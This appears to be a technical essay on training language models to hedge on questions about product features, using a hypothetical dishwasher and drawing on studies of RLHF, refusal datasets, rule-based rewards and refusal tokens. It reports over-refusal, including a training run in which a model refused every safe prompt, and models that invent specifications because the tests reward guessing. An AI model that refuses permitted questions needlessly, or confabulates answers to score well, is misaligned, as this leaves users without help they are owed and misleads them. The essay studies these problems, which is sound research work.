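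Another reader suggested that the argument applies only when fine-tuning changes the last few layers. If training adjusts every parameter, it might add the missing fact, as pretraining does. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that this prevents guessing. It compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA mainly taught models a style, while full fine-tuning made them more likely to hallucinate, with words borrowed from the fine-tuning examples. Borrowing words is not quite the habit of guessing that Schulman described.

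### How scores determine caution

Even if reinforcement learning is the right tool, its effect depends on the scores. Suppose the reward model gives a correct answer a score of u, an abstention v and a wrong answer w, with u highest and w lowest. A model with a probability p of being right expects to score p·u + (1 − p)·w if it answers. Leaving aside the penalty for moving away from the starting model, answering is the better choice when

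p > (v − w)/(u − w)

The right-hand side is the threshold t that training encourages. It depends on how far the score for abstaining is above the score for a wrong answer, as a fraction of the gap between the scores for wrong and correct answers.

Schulman pointed out that the reward models then in use at OpenAI predicted which of two answers was better, but gave no effective signal of how much better. The differences between their scores reflect how consistently people prefer one answer to another. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a hedge 88 percent of the time, a lead of two points, and the hedge over a wrong answer 73 percent of the time, a lead of one point. A model then gets the highest average score by answering when it is more than 1/3 sure and hedging otherwise. If the two percentages were swapped, the threshold would be 2/3. Raters rank the three replies in the same order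 in both cases, yet a model that is 40 percent sure should answer in the first case and hedge in the second. Neither threshold necessarily reflects how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

Raters also miss errors, which lowers the threshold of confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining. Suppose raters give 1 to an answer that looks correct, 0 to an abstention and −1 to an answer they recognise as wrong. If they recognise every wrong answer, the threshold is 1/2. If they recognise three-quarters of them and take the rest to be correct, a wrong answer scores −0.5 on average, and the threshold falls to 1/3. If they recognise only half, a wrong answer scores 0 on average and the threshold falls to 0, so the model does best by answering every question, however unsure it is.

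Labelers can easily misjudge product details, because someone without the manual can't tell an invented timer from a real one. Schulman mentioned that labelers may lack the information to verify a statement. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. This avoids some bad judgements, but it also removes comparisons on subjects where a model might most need to learn caution.

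If raters cannot check any answers in a category, they can only judge how the answers read, so their choices train the model the same way whether or not it can answer a question correctly. It learns to invent answers if they prefer specific answers to hedges, or to hedge on everything in the category, including questions it could answer, if they prefer hedges.

The reward model introduces errors of its own. It scores answers that no person has seen, and it may have no more information about the D410 than the model it is training. Goldberg suggests that when a question already has a human-written answer, a second model could instead compare the trained model's reply with that answer and score it automatically. For questions about products, the developer could take reference answers from manufacturers' manuals.

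Long answers make scoring harder still. Schulman noted that they usually mix correct and incorrect information, and that an error may be one line in a hundred lines of code. A reply about the D410 might describe its size and programmes correctly but invent the timer. A single score for the whole reply doesn't indicate which detail the model should hedge.

### When raters prefer confident answers

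Developers' instructions can favour confidence without mentioning it. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, but still told labelers to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice. A rater could easily apply this exception to the invented timer, because it answers the question directly, the possible error seems minor, and a dishwasher is not a high-stakes subject.

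There is also evidence that people dislike expressions of uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined human preference datasets used in post-training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which tended to favour answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. They also found that RLHF led models to state too much confidence.

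Together, the two studies suggest how the bias could pass from people to a reward model and then to the trained model. They are historical evidence, however, because developers have replaced both the models and much of the human feedback since 2024. Schulman described RLHF at the time as depending on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". A confident false answer can meet that standard if nobody checks it.

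### When raters reward humility

InstructGPT had the opposite problem, which Ouyang and colleagues call overhedging. They asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer began with the claim that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed seven factors, such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material. Only at the end did the answer mention that the pumpkin might crack or be destroyed, though the researchers thought complete destruction likely.

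The researchers suspect that this was partly because they told labelers to reward *epistemic humility*, or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may therefore have favoured hedged answers in general, and the reward model learned that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a second model without the instruction, but it fits the threshold formula. If raters reward a hedge for its wording, v rises towards u, and the threshold approaches 1 even for questions the model can answer.

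Hedging did not make InstructGPT reliable. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, and that many theories might explain the apparent need but no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The reply hedged but still accepted the absurd premise. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn how to handle them. They chose their examples to illustrate mistakes, so the examples don't show how common the mistakes were.

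The instructions for the final evaluation covered one such case. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, answering "It's not totally clear" is misleading, and the model should correct the premise. Raters who follow this rule have to judge whether uncertainty is justified, not just whether the answer expresses it. This is easy for a well-known public figure but much harder for the D410, where the rater would need to know whether the machine has a timer and whether the model had any good grounds for its answer.

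Labelers rewarded helpfulness on some prompts and humility on others, and the model had to infer from their choices where each was appropriate. The same model can therefore both overhedge and invent answers. Ouyang and colleagues thought that adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that bring out mistakes, could greatly reduce both overhedging and the acceptance of false premises. For products, this would mean pairing questions about machines the model knows well with questions about machines it doesn't, so that raters can penalise unnecessary caution as well as invention.

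### Refusals in the training data

The mix of prompts matters too. Only 12.4 percent of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model were questions to be answered from general knowledge, while 45.6 percent asked for a piece of writing. A particular kind of product question is likely to be rare in such a mix, so the reward model has to score refusals about products largely from what it learned on other subjects.

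Many of the refusals a model learns from may concern harm. Von Recum and colleagues note that outsiders know little about what post-training data contains, because companies keep most of it private. To study the public datasets, they searched for refusals by hand and with a language model, then looked for similar examples. One person labelled more than 8,600 of the results, and four people independently labelled another 500 refusals. They also generated 8,000 artificial examples for each of their 16 categories of refusal. Equal numbers help train a program to recognise refusals, but they don't show how often each kind occurs in real data.

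Their review of earlier research covers many detailed collections of requests that a model should decline because they are harmful, but far fewer of requests that a model cannot fulfil. Developers whose priorities matched those of the earlier research would have much more material for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests than for teaching it to admit that it lacks reliable knowledge.

This imbalance could make a model either too cautious or not cautious enough. If a reward model has mostly seen people approve of refusals to dangerous requests, it may treat a refusal to answer a harmless question about a dishwasher as unhelpful and give it a low score. Or it may learn to reward the wording of refusals whatever the subject, and give a high score to a refusal that the user did not need. The number of refusals alone is not enough to tell which is more likely, because the result also depends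 on the answers that raters compared them with. A reward model learns something different when raters prefer a refusal to an invented specification than when they prefer it to a correct one.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge models by their scores on public tests, many of which count only correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises a paper in which Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On such tests, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so v and w are equal and the threshold is 0. If a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing each answer correctly on a test of 100 product questions, it can expect 20 points if it guesses every time and none if it abstains. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

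Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are graded, instead of only adding separate tests for hallucination. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent, and 9 at 90 percent.

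With this penalty, a model gets the highest expected score by following the stated threshold t. If its probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50 percent, the model that guesses all 100 product questions would get 20 right and 80 wrong, for a score of −60, while abstaining on all of them would score 0. The AA-Omniscience test uses the same scores of 1, 0 and −1, so answering also raises the expected score there only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

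The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the paper, replied that the idea was not new. Goldberg's 2023 post had already suggested a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers. Goldberg also warned that such a reward "is not easy to get right" and that models might learn to say "I don't know" too often. The more distinctive part of the paper's proposal is stating the threshold openly in tests that developers already compete on.

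The benefit of better grading depends on how well the model can estimate its chance of being right and on how the tests affect training. A test used only to compare finished models cannot change a model's parameters, although it can influence which model developers release and which training methods they keep. When the same kind of right-or-wrong check provides the reward for reinforcement learning, it affects the model directly, because training then favours any guess that might be correct. In ordinary RLHF, human preferences can reward a hedge even if every public test penalises it. InstructGPT's hedged answer about the pumpkin is therefore hard to attribute to tests that reward guessing.

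## How is a default response trained into one category of question?

A developer who wants a model to hedge on questions about product features has to train this in through prompts, example answers and rankings. The closest published methods each cover part of this task. The best known date from 2023 and 2024, and most either use supervised fine-tuning alone or deal with refusing harmful requests, so they are indirect evidence about how to train a model to hedge by default where its knowledge is weak.

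### Measuring where the model fails

The developer first asks the model many questions of several kinds and checks its answers against a reliable source, such as manufacturers' manuals. Suppose the results are as follows, with 300 questions of each kind.

| Kind of question | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a named machine | Does the Calder D410 have a delay timer? | 46% |
| Feature of a named machine, manual supplied | The same question with the manual's page on the controls | 3% |
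| How such machines work | What does a delay timer do? | 2% |
| Care of such machines | How do I clean the filter? | 5% |

Testing more questions gives a more precise estimate of a category's error rate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the usual 95 percent margin for a score S on N questions as 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N). For an error rate of 46 percent, the margin is about 6 points either way with 300 questions and 18 points with 30, so with 30 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 64 percent. How high the error rate must be to justify a default response depends on how much harm wrong answers do.

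Meta used a similar test to create training data. Its principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and should not try to add knowledge. The procedure had six steps:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the snippet.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the snippet as the reference.
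5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to that question.

The model learns to decline only the questions it failed. A developer who wants a rule for a whole category could use the first five steps to measure error rates, then apply the default to every question in the category. Manuals would be a better source than pretraining text, because a developer can't use snippets of pretraining text to find errors about machines that went on sale after the text was collected.

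Meta's test can also miss guesses that are right by chance. If the D410 does have a delay timer, a model that answers "yes" for every dishwasher will pass on this question without any information about the machine. The developer should therefore include dishwashers without a timer, and ask for details that are harder to guess, such as the longest delay. The factuality section of Meta's paper shows that a large developer used the method, but gives no evidence of how well it worked, such as how much the refusals reduced invention.

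### Drawing the edge and describing the response

The results in the table suggest that the model should give the default response when the answer depends on a fact about one particular product and the model has to recall that fact. It should plainly answer a general question about delay timers, which doesn't depend on such a fact, and a question that comes with the manual, where the model can read the fact instead of recalling it.

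Other questions are harder to classify. "Do Calder dishwashers have delay timers?" mentions a brand but no particular machine, while "What does the delay timer on the D410 do?" is really about how timers work, even though it names a machine. The developer can test each of these kinds of question separately and use its error rate to decide whether it belongs in the category. It also helps to have two people sort the same questions independently and to rewrite the rule wherever they disagree.

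Even with a careful rule, some disagreement will remain over how to label prompts. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a detailed written policy to train models at OpenAI to refuse harmful requests. They labelled each prompt both by hand and automatically. The human labels agreed for 85 percent of the prompts that the automatic method marked as ones to answer. Agreement was 90 percent for prompts that called for a firm refusal and 96 percent for those that called for a gentler one.

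Mu and colleagues kept the definition of each category separate from the description of the right response to it. Their policy had three types of response: a brief refusal with a short apology, a more sympathetic refusal for people who want to harm themselves, and a full answer. A developer could write a similar description for product features:

- The reply admits that the model cannot confirm this feature for this machine.
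- It says what is true of most such machines, if that helps.
- It refers the user to the manual or the maker's website.
- It does not state any unconfirmed feature of the named machine as fact.
- It stays within two or three sentences.

When instructions are vague, raters fill the gaps with their own preferences. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Similarly, if raters reward dishwasher replies that give specific directions to the manual, the model may learn to invent a web address for it. The description should therefore tell raters to mark down any address they cannot verify.

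### Collecting questions on both sides

The developer needs questions inside the category and similar questions just outside it. Without the questions outside it, the model could learn to hedge on every prompt that mentions a dishwasher, for example, including those outside the category.

CoCoNot, a public dataset that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, contains both kinds of question for a wide range of refusals. Its name stands for "contextually, comply not". Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a post by the research institute behind the dataset, describes what a model should do with several kinds of request:

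- *Incomplete* requests contain a false premise or lack necessary information, as in a question about when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*. The model should correct the premise, ask for clarification or cover several possibilities.
- *Unsupported* requests go beyond what the model can do or what its training text covers. The model should acknowledge the limit, then decline or give a partial answer.
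- *Indeterminate* requests have no single right answer. The model should point this out, and may decline, give an approximate answer or summarise several views.
- *Humanizing* requests treat the model as a person. Whether it should decline depends on what the developer built it for.

A fifth category covers safety. Product questions most resemble the unsupported requests, but many of those are impossible for the model to answer, such as asking a text-only model for a drawing. In the invented test above, the model answered 54 percent of feature questions correctly, so a refusal would often withhold a correct answer, which is a reason to prefer a hedge.

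CoCoNot includes *contrast* questions, which a model should answer even though they resemble questions it should decline. One asks how to break into the car detailing business, which a model might mistake for a question about breaking into cars. The training set has about 10,000 examples of refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples. The test set has 1,000 questions to decline and 379 contrast questions.

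Ai2 used the dataset to train Tülu 2 7B, a small open model. Among the supervised methods, further training with LoRA gave the best balance. The model declined more of the requests it should decline, kept its general abilities, and had the lowest over-refusal rate of the supervised versions. Preference tuning on contrast questions then reduced over-refusal further. Supervised training followed by preference tuning would also suit the dishwasher default.

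Contrast questions are most useful when they differ from the target questions in one respect. The developer could pair "Does the D410 have a delay timer?" with the same question with the manual page included, and with "What does the delay timer on the D410 do?" The shared words make it harder for the model to learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a product number appears.

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had a language model write two sets of about 2,000 questions about time. The questions to decline were based on news articles from after the training cutoff, and the contrast questions were based on articles from 1990 to 2020. The instructions suggested phrases such as "this year" for the first set but forbade them for the second. This was a mistake, because a model could learn to decline questions because of these phrases, even if it knew the answer.

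The answers to the contrast questions were a more serious problem. The instructions told the model to answer no matter what, to make up information if necessary, and not to admit it. This was enough for an experiment that measured only whether a model answered or declined, but in training for the dishwasher default, such answers would teach the model to invent specifications. Answers to questions outside the category have to be correct, and preferably the questions are ones the model already answers correctly in testing.

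### Why the model needs seed answers

Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a model produces, so Goldberg suggests starting with supervised examples of "I don't know". After training on these examples, the model gives that reply often enough for reinforcement learning to reward it.

Suppose the model hedges on a feature question with probability q, and training samples 16 answers to each question. The probability that at least one is a hedge is

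1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

If q, the chance that a sampled answer hedges, is 1 in 1,000, the algorithm has a hedge to reward on only about 1.6 percent of questions. If seed answers raise q to 1 in 10, it has one on 81 percent, and reinforcement learning can then do most of the remaining training.

Some models start out almost never hedging on prompts they cannot answer. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, tested for this behavior. A version without any training aimed at factual accuracy hedged on 0 percent of such prompts.

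Jain and colleagues tested where in training refusals have the most effect. A model with ordinary supervised training declined 12.1 percent of the time-related questions it should have declined. Adding about 2,000 refusals to the supervised data raised the rate to 66.8 percent. When they instead added about 2,000 to the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), the rate was only 21.6 percent, even though refusals made up a larger share of that smaller dataset. The sampling problem can't explain this result, because DPO uses prepared pairs of answers. The result suggests that comparisons alone are a weak way to introduce a new kind of reply.

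Seed answers matter less if the model already gives the desired reply fairly often. Mu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without them and still got a model that reliably avoided harmful content, though it over-refused more. Their starting model's supervised fine-tuning used only helpful conversations, but the model already avoided harmful content much of the time. A model that has always answered questions about dishwashers probably needs seed answers more.

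A model can write some or all of the seed answers. Mu and colleagues instructed a model to produce replies with the desired traits, checked the replies automatically, and sampled again when a trait was missing. They used the best replies for supervised fine-tuning. A developer could generate replies this way from the description of the dishwasher reply, then remove the instructions from the prompts before training so that the model learns to hedge without them.

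The seeds should also include plain answers to contrast questions. If they contain only hedges, the model may start reinforcement learning already tending to hedge on everything. If it hedges on every sample, there are no plain answers to reward.

### One comparison set

Raters next compare several replies to the same prompt. Suppose the D410's manual states that users can delay the start by up to 12 hours. Raters see the four replies below twice, first with the question alone and then with the manual page added. Rank 1 is the best.

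| Reply | Question alone | With the manual page |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't confirm whether the D410 has one. Many dishwashers do, often behind a button marked with a clock. The manual will say." | 1 | 2 |
| "I don't have reliable information about the D410." | 2 | 3 |
| "Yes. It has a 24-hour timer, which you set in one-hour steps." | 3= | 4 |
| "Yes. You can delay the start by up to 12 hours." | 3= | 1 |

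When the question comes alone, it is in the category, and the hedge ranks above the invented specification. Adding the manual page takes the question out of the category, and the plain answer then ranks above the hedge. The two rankings give the reward model eleven pairs instead of twelve because of the tie.

The correct answer about the 12-hour delay ties for last in the first column by design, because under the category rule, raters mark down any specific claim that the model could not have checked, even if it is true. Raters often can't recognise an invented specification, and this rule means they don't need to know anything about the D410. However, training this way also discourages correct answers from memory. If raters instead looked up each machine and rewarded correct answers, they would be training a question-level rule.

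The second column also matters because, outside the category, refusals have to be rated worse than answers often enough. Mu and colleagues found this when a training run failed. They had human raters score replies to unsafe prompts and to safe ones that resembled them. After reinforcement learning, the model refused every safe prompt in their test. They traced this to the ratings for safe prompts, only a third of which included a refusal rated as bad. The data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. These safety ratings made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to make the model refuse safe prompts.

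To fix this, they replaced one of the weaker replies to each safe prompt in the data with a stock refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything. For dishwashers, the developer should likewise include a needless hedge and a needless refusal among the replies to every contrast question, so that both rank below the plain answer.

### Training and checking the reward model

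The developer trains the reward model on these comparisons together with its ordinary preference data. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer can test the reward model on comparisons left out of its training. Mu and colleagues used an error rate, the share of comparisons with the ideal reply in which the reward model scored the other reply higher. The developer should calculate this rate separately for questions inside and outside the category.

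The reward model's average scores are also worth checking before reinforcement learning, because finding a problem then takes much less work than finding it afterward. In the failed run, refusals of safe prompts got almost the same average score as helpful answers. If the same were true of dishwasher contrast questions, reinforcement learning could make needless hedging routine with little loss of reward.

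Mu and colleagues also developed an alternative to teaching the whole policy through human rankings. Their *rule-based rewards* add a second score to the ordinary reward model's score. They first divide the description of a good reply into simple statements that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given reply. The total reward for a reply y to a prompt x is

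R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here r is the ordinary reward model's score, each φ is the probability that a statement is true, and each w is that statement's weight.

For the dishwasher default, three statements might be that the reply admits it can't confirm the feature (weight 1), that it states a feature of the named machine as fact (weight −2), and that it refers to the manual (weight 0.5). Suppose the ordinary reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, with 1.5 for the invented timer and 0.5 for the hedge. The probabilities that the three statements are true of the hedge are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.90, so the rules add 1.3 and the total is 1.8. For the invented timer, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.98 and 0.05, so the rules subtract about 1.9 and the total is −0.4, which is now about 2.2 points below the hedge.

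The researchers did not need to guess the weights. They generated four replies to each prompt, with a known order from best to worst, and adjusted the weights to reproduce that order. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimised

max(0, 1 + R(x, worse) − R(x, better))

This penalty disappears once the better reply leads by at least one point. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, because there are so few weights to fit. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal.

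The method also needed little human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the questions they put to the grading model. That model's average accuracy on the individual statements rose with its size, from 44 percent for the smallest version to 94 percent for the largest.

In a human evaluation, the helpful-only model avoided disallowed content in 93.6 percent of its replies and did not refuse 98.1 percent of the prompts it should have answered. These figures were 100 and 84.7 percent with human safety ratings, after the repair, and 97.3 and 97.0 percent with rule-based rewards. Compared with the human ratings, the rule-based rewards made the model slightly less safe but much less prone to over-refusal. Scores on four general ability tests stayed about the same.

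These results concern harm refusals, but the method may also work fairly well for a category of question that a model answers poorly. The researchers expect it to work best where a developer can state the desired behaviour as explicit rules that are easy to judge. A grading model can easily check whether a reply states a feature of a named machine as fact. A question-level rule would require it to judge whether the reply's confidence matches the trained model's knowledge, which would be much harder.

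### Running reinforcement learning and testing the result

During reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts from both sides of the category's edge, along with ordinary prompts on other subjects. Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts that called for firm refusals and prompts that called for answers, and found that changing the ratio could improve safety or reduce over-refusal, but at the expense of the other. Their model wrote sympathetic refusals poorly when prompts that called for them were about a quarter as common as prompts that called for answers. Making the two about equally common improved the style of these refusals without harming the other safety metrics. If the model's hedges on dishwasher questions are clumsy, adding more prompts that call for them may help.

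The developer then tests the model on new feature questions and new contrast questions, preferably about brands that were not in the training data. Suppose the model hedges on 94 percent of the feature questions and 12 percent of the contrast questions. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how often users ask each kind. If users ask 1,000 feature questions and 10,000 questions like the contrast set, the model hedges correctly 940 times and needlessly 1,200 times. The test should also include unrelated subjects, since training a model to refuse one kind of question can make it refuse very different ones.

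A single count of refusals can mislead because it combines refusals made for different reasons. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which studies refusals to answer questions about images, sorts replies into four groups: attempted answers, refusals for lack of evidence, refusals on safety grounds, and refusals without a clear reason. If the model refuses the D410 question on safety grounds, training has produced the wrong kind of refusal. The scheme counts hedged answers as attempts, so a developer who trains a default hedge would need to add a fifth group for hedged answers.

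Asking each question several times is also useful, because a model may not respond the same way each time. Jain and colleagues sampled five replies to each CoCoNot test question from a model with ordinary refusal training. The model gave the same type of response all five times for 81 percent of the questions. For the rest, it declined on some attempts and answered on others.

### Refusal tokens

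Testing may show that the default is too strong or too weak, and retraining to correct it is slow. Jain and colleagues developed a way to adjust refusals after training. They started every reply in the supervised training data with a special token, one for refusals and another for answers. The trained model then produces one of these tokens before the rest of its reply, and the probability it gives to the refusal token shows how likely it is to decline.

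The developer chooses a threshold T between 0 and 1. If the probability of the refusal marker is above T, the system inserts that marker and the model usually continues with a refusal. Lowering the threshold therefore produces more refusals without changing the model's parameters. If each category has its own marker, the developer can adjust one category at a time.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on general chat data, then on versions of that data that added CoCoNot's refusals, its contrast examples and the markers. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each resulting model declined, before any threshold adjustment. Higher is better in every column except the last.

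| Training | Humanizing | Incomplete | Indeterminate | Safety | Unsupported | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat only | 69.1 | 37.7 | 38.7 | 55.2 | 40.6 | 1.3 |
| Refusals added | 86.6 | 92.4 | 77.7 | 99.2 | 85.9 | 31.8 |
| Refusals and contrast examples added | 84.0 | 86.6 | 80.4 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 |
| The same, with one refusal marker | 87.8 | 90.7 | 85.8 | 99.5 | 90.4 | 13.3 |
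| The same, with a marker per category | 85.2 | 88.8 | 85.6 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 11.6 |

Training on refusals more than doubled the refusal rate for unsupported requests, the category closest to product questions. But the model also declined almost a third of the contrast questions. Adding one contrast example for every ten refusals reduced this to 18.2 percent, and the markers reduced it further. One marker and several differed by only about six of the 379 contrast questions, which is weak evidence about which is better. A language model judged only whether each reply declined, not whether it was accurate, so an invented answer to a contrast question counted as a success.

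Separate markers were more useful when the researchers changed the thresholds. They set the threshold T to 0.1 for the two categories that models tended to decline least often. Refusals rose from 85.2 to 90.1 percent for humanizing requests and from 85.6 to 93.6 percent for indeterminate ones. Refusals of contrast questions rose only from 11.6 to 11.9 percent, whereas with a single marker the same threshold raised them from 13.3 to 22.8 percent. The researchers chose the threshold using the same test questions they used for the results, so the benefit might be smaller on new questions.

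Blocking one marker at a time reduced refusals in that marker's category and had little effect on the others. The exception was humanizing requests, which the model kept refusing under other markers. Many of these requests fit several categories. For example, a model could decline to recommend a stock because it lacks current prices or because financial advice is risky. A question about which dishwasher detergent is safe for a baby's bottles could also fit more than one category.

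The model's reply does not always match the marker before it. After the single refusal marker, the model declined 1,019 times and answered 29 times. After the answer marker, it answered 277 times and declined 46 times. Many of the 29 replies began with a disclaimer and then gave an answer, which the judge did not count as a refusal. Such a reply could be the right one if the goal is to hedge by default.

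A developer could give questions about unconfirmed product features their own marker. If a later version of the assistant can search a catalogue, the developer could then weaken the default without new training by raising the threshold on the marker's probability. But that probability probably depends on how closely a question resembles the ones the developer chose to decline, and it may not reflect the chance that the answer is wrong. Changing the threshold therefore would not turn a rule for the whole category into a good rule for individual questions.

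The experiments also ended with supervised fine-tuning. Later reinforcement learning could change the markers' probabilities, so a developer who uses both methods should set the thresholds after both are finished.

### Later work on separate refusals

Researchers have since looked for ways to detect or control refusals without adding tokens. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) detects refusals and other stock replies from the first step of generation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why early detection can work. It found an internal signal in Qwen3-1.7B that separated refusals from wrong answers. The ten tokens most closely associated with this signal were all forms of "as", a common opening for the model's refusals. The signal therefore seems to mark a commitment to that opening rather than general self-knowledge. A refusal token makes a similar commitment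 explicit and adjustable.

It is less clear how independent different kinds of refusal are inside a model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds and found a distinct direction in the network's activity for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability or information. Yet strengthening any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between proper refusals and over-refusals. The proposed explanation is that all 11 kinds share a core, while features specific to each mainly affect the style of the refusal.

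Jain and colleagues achieved separate control, which seems at odds with this result, but their model had learned a different marker for each category, and the 2026 study changed models' internal activity directly. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites other work from the same year in which fine-tuning with refusal tokens produced directions that matched the categories. Separate control may therefore depend on training the model to distinguish the categories from the start. A developer whose model answers one category poorly has reason to give the hedges for that category their own label and wording in the training data, so that the model does not learn them as a kind of harm refusal.

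## Should a model decline the whole category or judge each question?

Goldberg calls a category rule a weak proxy for abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer, but this compares the rule with perfect self-knowledge, which no model has. A model that judges each question has to estimate whether it will be right, and that estimate is also a proxy. Which rule does better depends on how accurate the estimate is and how much harm a wrong answer does.

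### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If λ = 3, one wrong answer does as much harm as three correct answers do good. A developer might choose λ = 1 for a detail that the user can check at a glance, and a higher value for a detail that could decide a purchase.

As in ordinary RLHF, these scores set a threshold for answering. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is above 0 when

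p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50 percent for λ = 1 and 75 percent for λ = 3, as in the test grading that Kalai and colleagues propose.

The inequality also applies to a model's overall results. A model that answers C questions correctly and E wrongly scores C − λE. This score is above 0 exactly when the model's accuracy on the questions it answered is higher than λ/(1 + λ), or equivalently, when λ is less than C/E. C/E is therefore the model's *break-even penalty*. At any higher penalty, the developer would do better to have the model decline everything.

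### A worked comparison

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about products. Of these, 400 are easy, mostly about well-known machines, and the model would get 90 percent of them right. The other 600 are hard, and it would get 20 percent right. The table compares five policies, two of which use an imperfect self-check to judge each question. With the rough self-check, the model answers 80 percent of the easy questions and 20 percent of the hard ones. With the better one, it answers 90 percent of the easy questions and 5 percent of the hard ones.

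| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 480 | 520 | 0 | −40 | −1,080 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer exactly the 400 easy questions | 360 | 40 | 600 | 320 | 240 |
| Rough self-check | 312 | 128 | 560 | 184 | −72 |
| Better self-check | 330 | 60 | 610 | 270 | 150 |

At λ = 3, the category rule beats the rough self-check even though it withholds 312 correct answers. The rough check is right on 71 percent of the questions it lets through, just short of the 75 percent it needs to break even. It falls short because the 120 hard questions it lets through lose 264 points, while the easy ones gain only 192. At λ = 1, the rough check easily beats the category rule. The rough check breaks even at a λ of about 2.4, and the better check does so at 5.5.

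The mix of questions matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 100 of the 1,000 questions were easy, the better self-check would answer 90 of those correctly and 45 of the hard ones incorrectly, scoring −45 at λ = 3. A check that works well on a mixed category can therefore score worse than declining every question in a category where the model knows almost nothing.

Scoring a declined question as zero suits a flat refusal, but a hedge that explains what most dishwashers do and points to the manual has some value. If that hedge scores 0.2, the category rule, which hedges on all 1,000 questions, scores 200. The better self-check, using the same hedge on the 610 questions it declines, scores 272 at λ = 3. Its lead over the category rule shrinks from 150 points to 72, and the threshold for answering rises from 75 to 80 percent. A useful hedge therefore reduces the advantage of self-checking,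 though at λ = 1 even the rough check still beats the category rule, 296 to 200.

### Preferring refusal only beyond the model's knowledge

The comparison depends on how good a self-check training can produce. In a helpfulness-oriented reward model, a refusal and a wrong answer both count as unhelpful. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, changed the comparisons that train the reward model so that they depend on what the language model can do. Their method, *reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback* (RLKF), samples several answers to each arithmetic question and checks them automatically:

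- If every answer is correct, the reward model learns to prefer a correct answer to a refusal.
- If only some are correct, it learns to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one.
- If none is correct, it learns to prefer a refusal to a wrong answer.

Raters following the category rule would mark down a true statement about the Calder D410's delay timer if the model had made it from memory. RLKF would rank the same statement above a refusal, provided the model answered the question correctly every time.

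Xu and colleagues tested RLKF on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Without instructions to be careful, the model answered 36.1 percent of the arithmetic questions correctly and 59.4 percent wrongly. After RLKF, wrong answers fell to 11.9 percent and correct answers fell only to 31.9 percent, and the model refused the rest. Training with an ordinary helpfulness reward model did much worse, with 27.4 percent correct and 40.9 percent wrong. The RLKF model's break-even penalty was about 2.7, so at λ = 3 it would still have scored slightly below zero.

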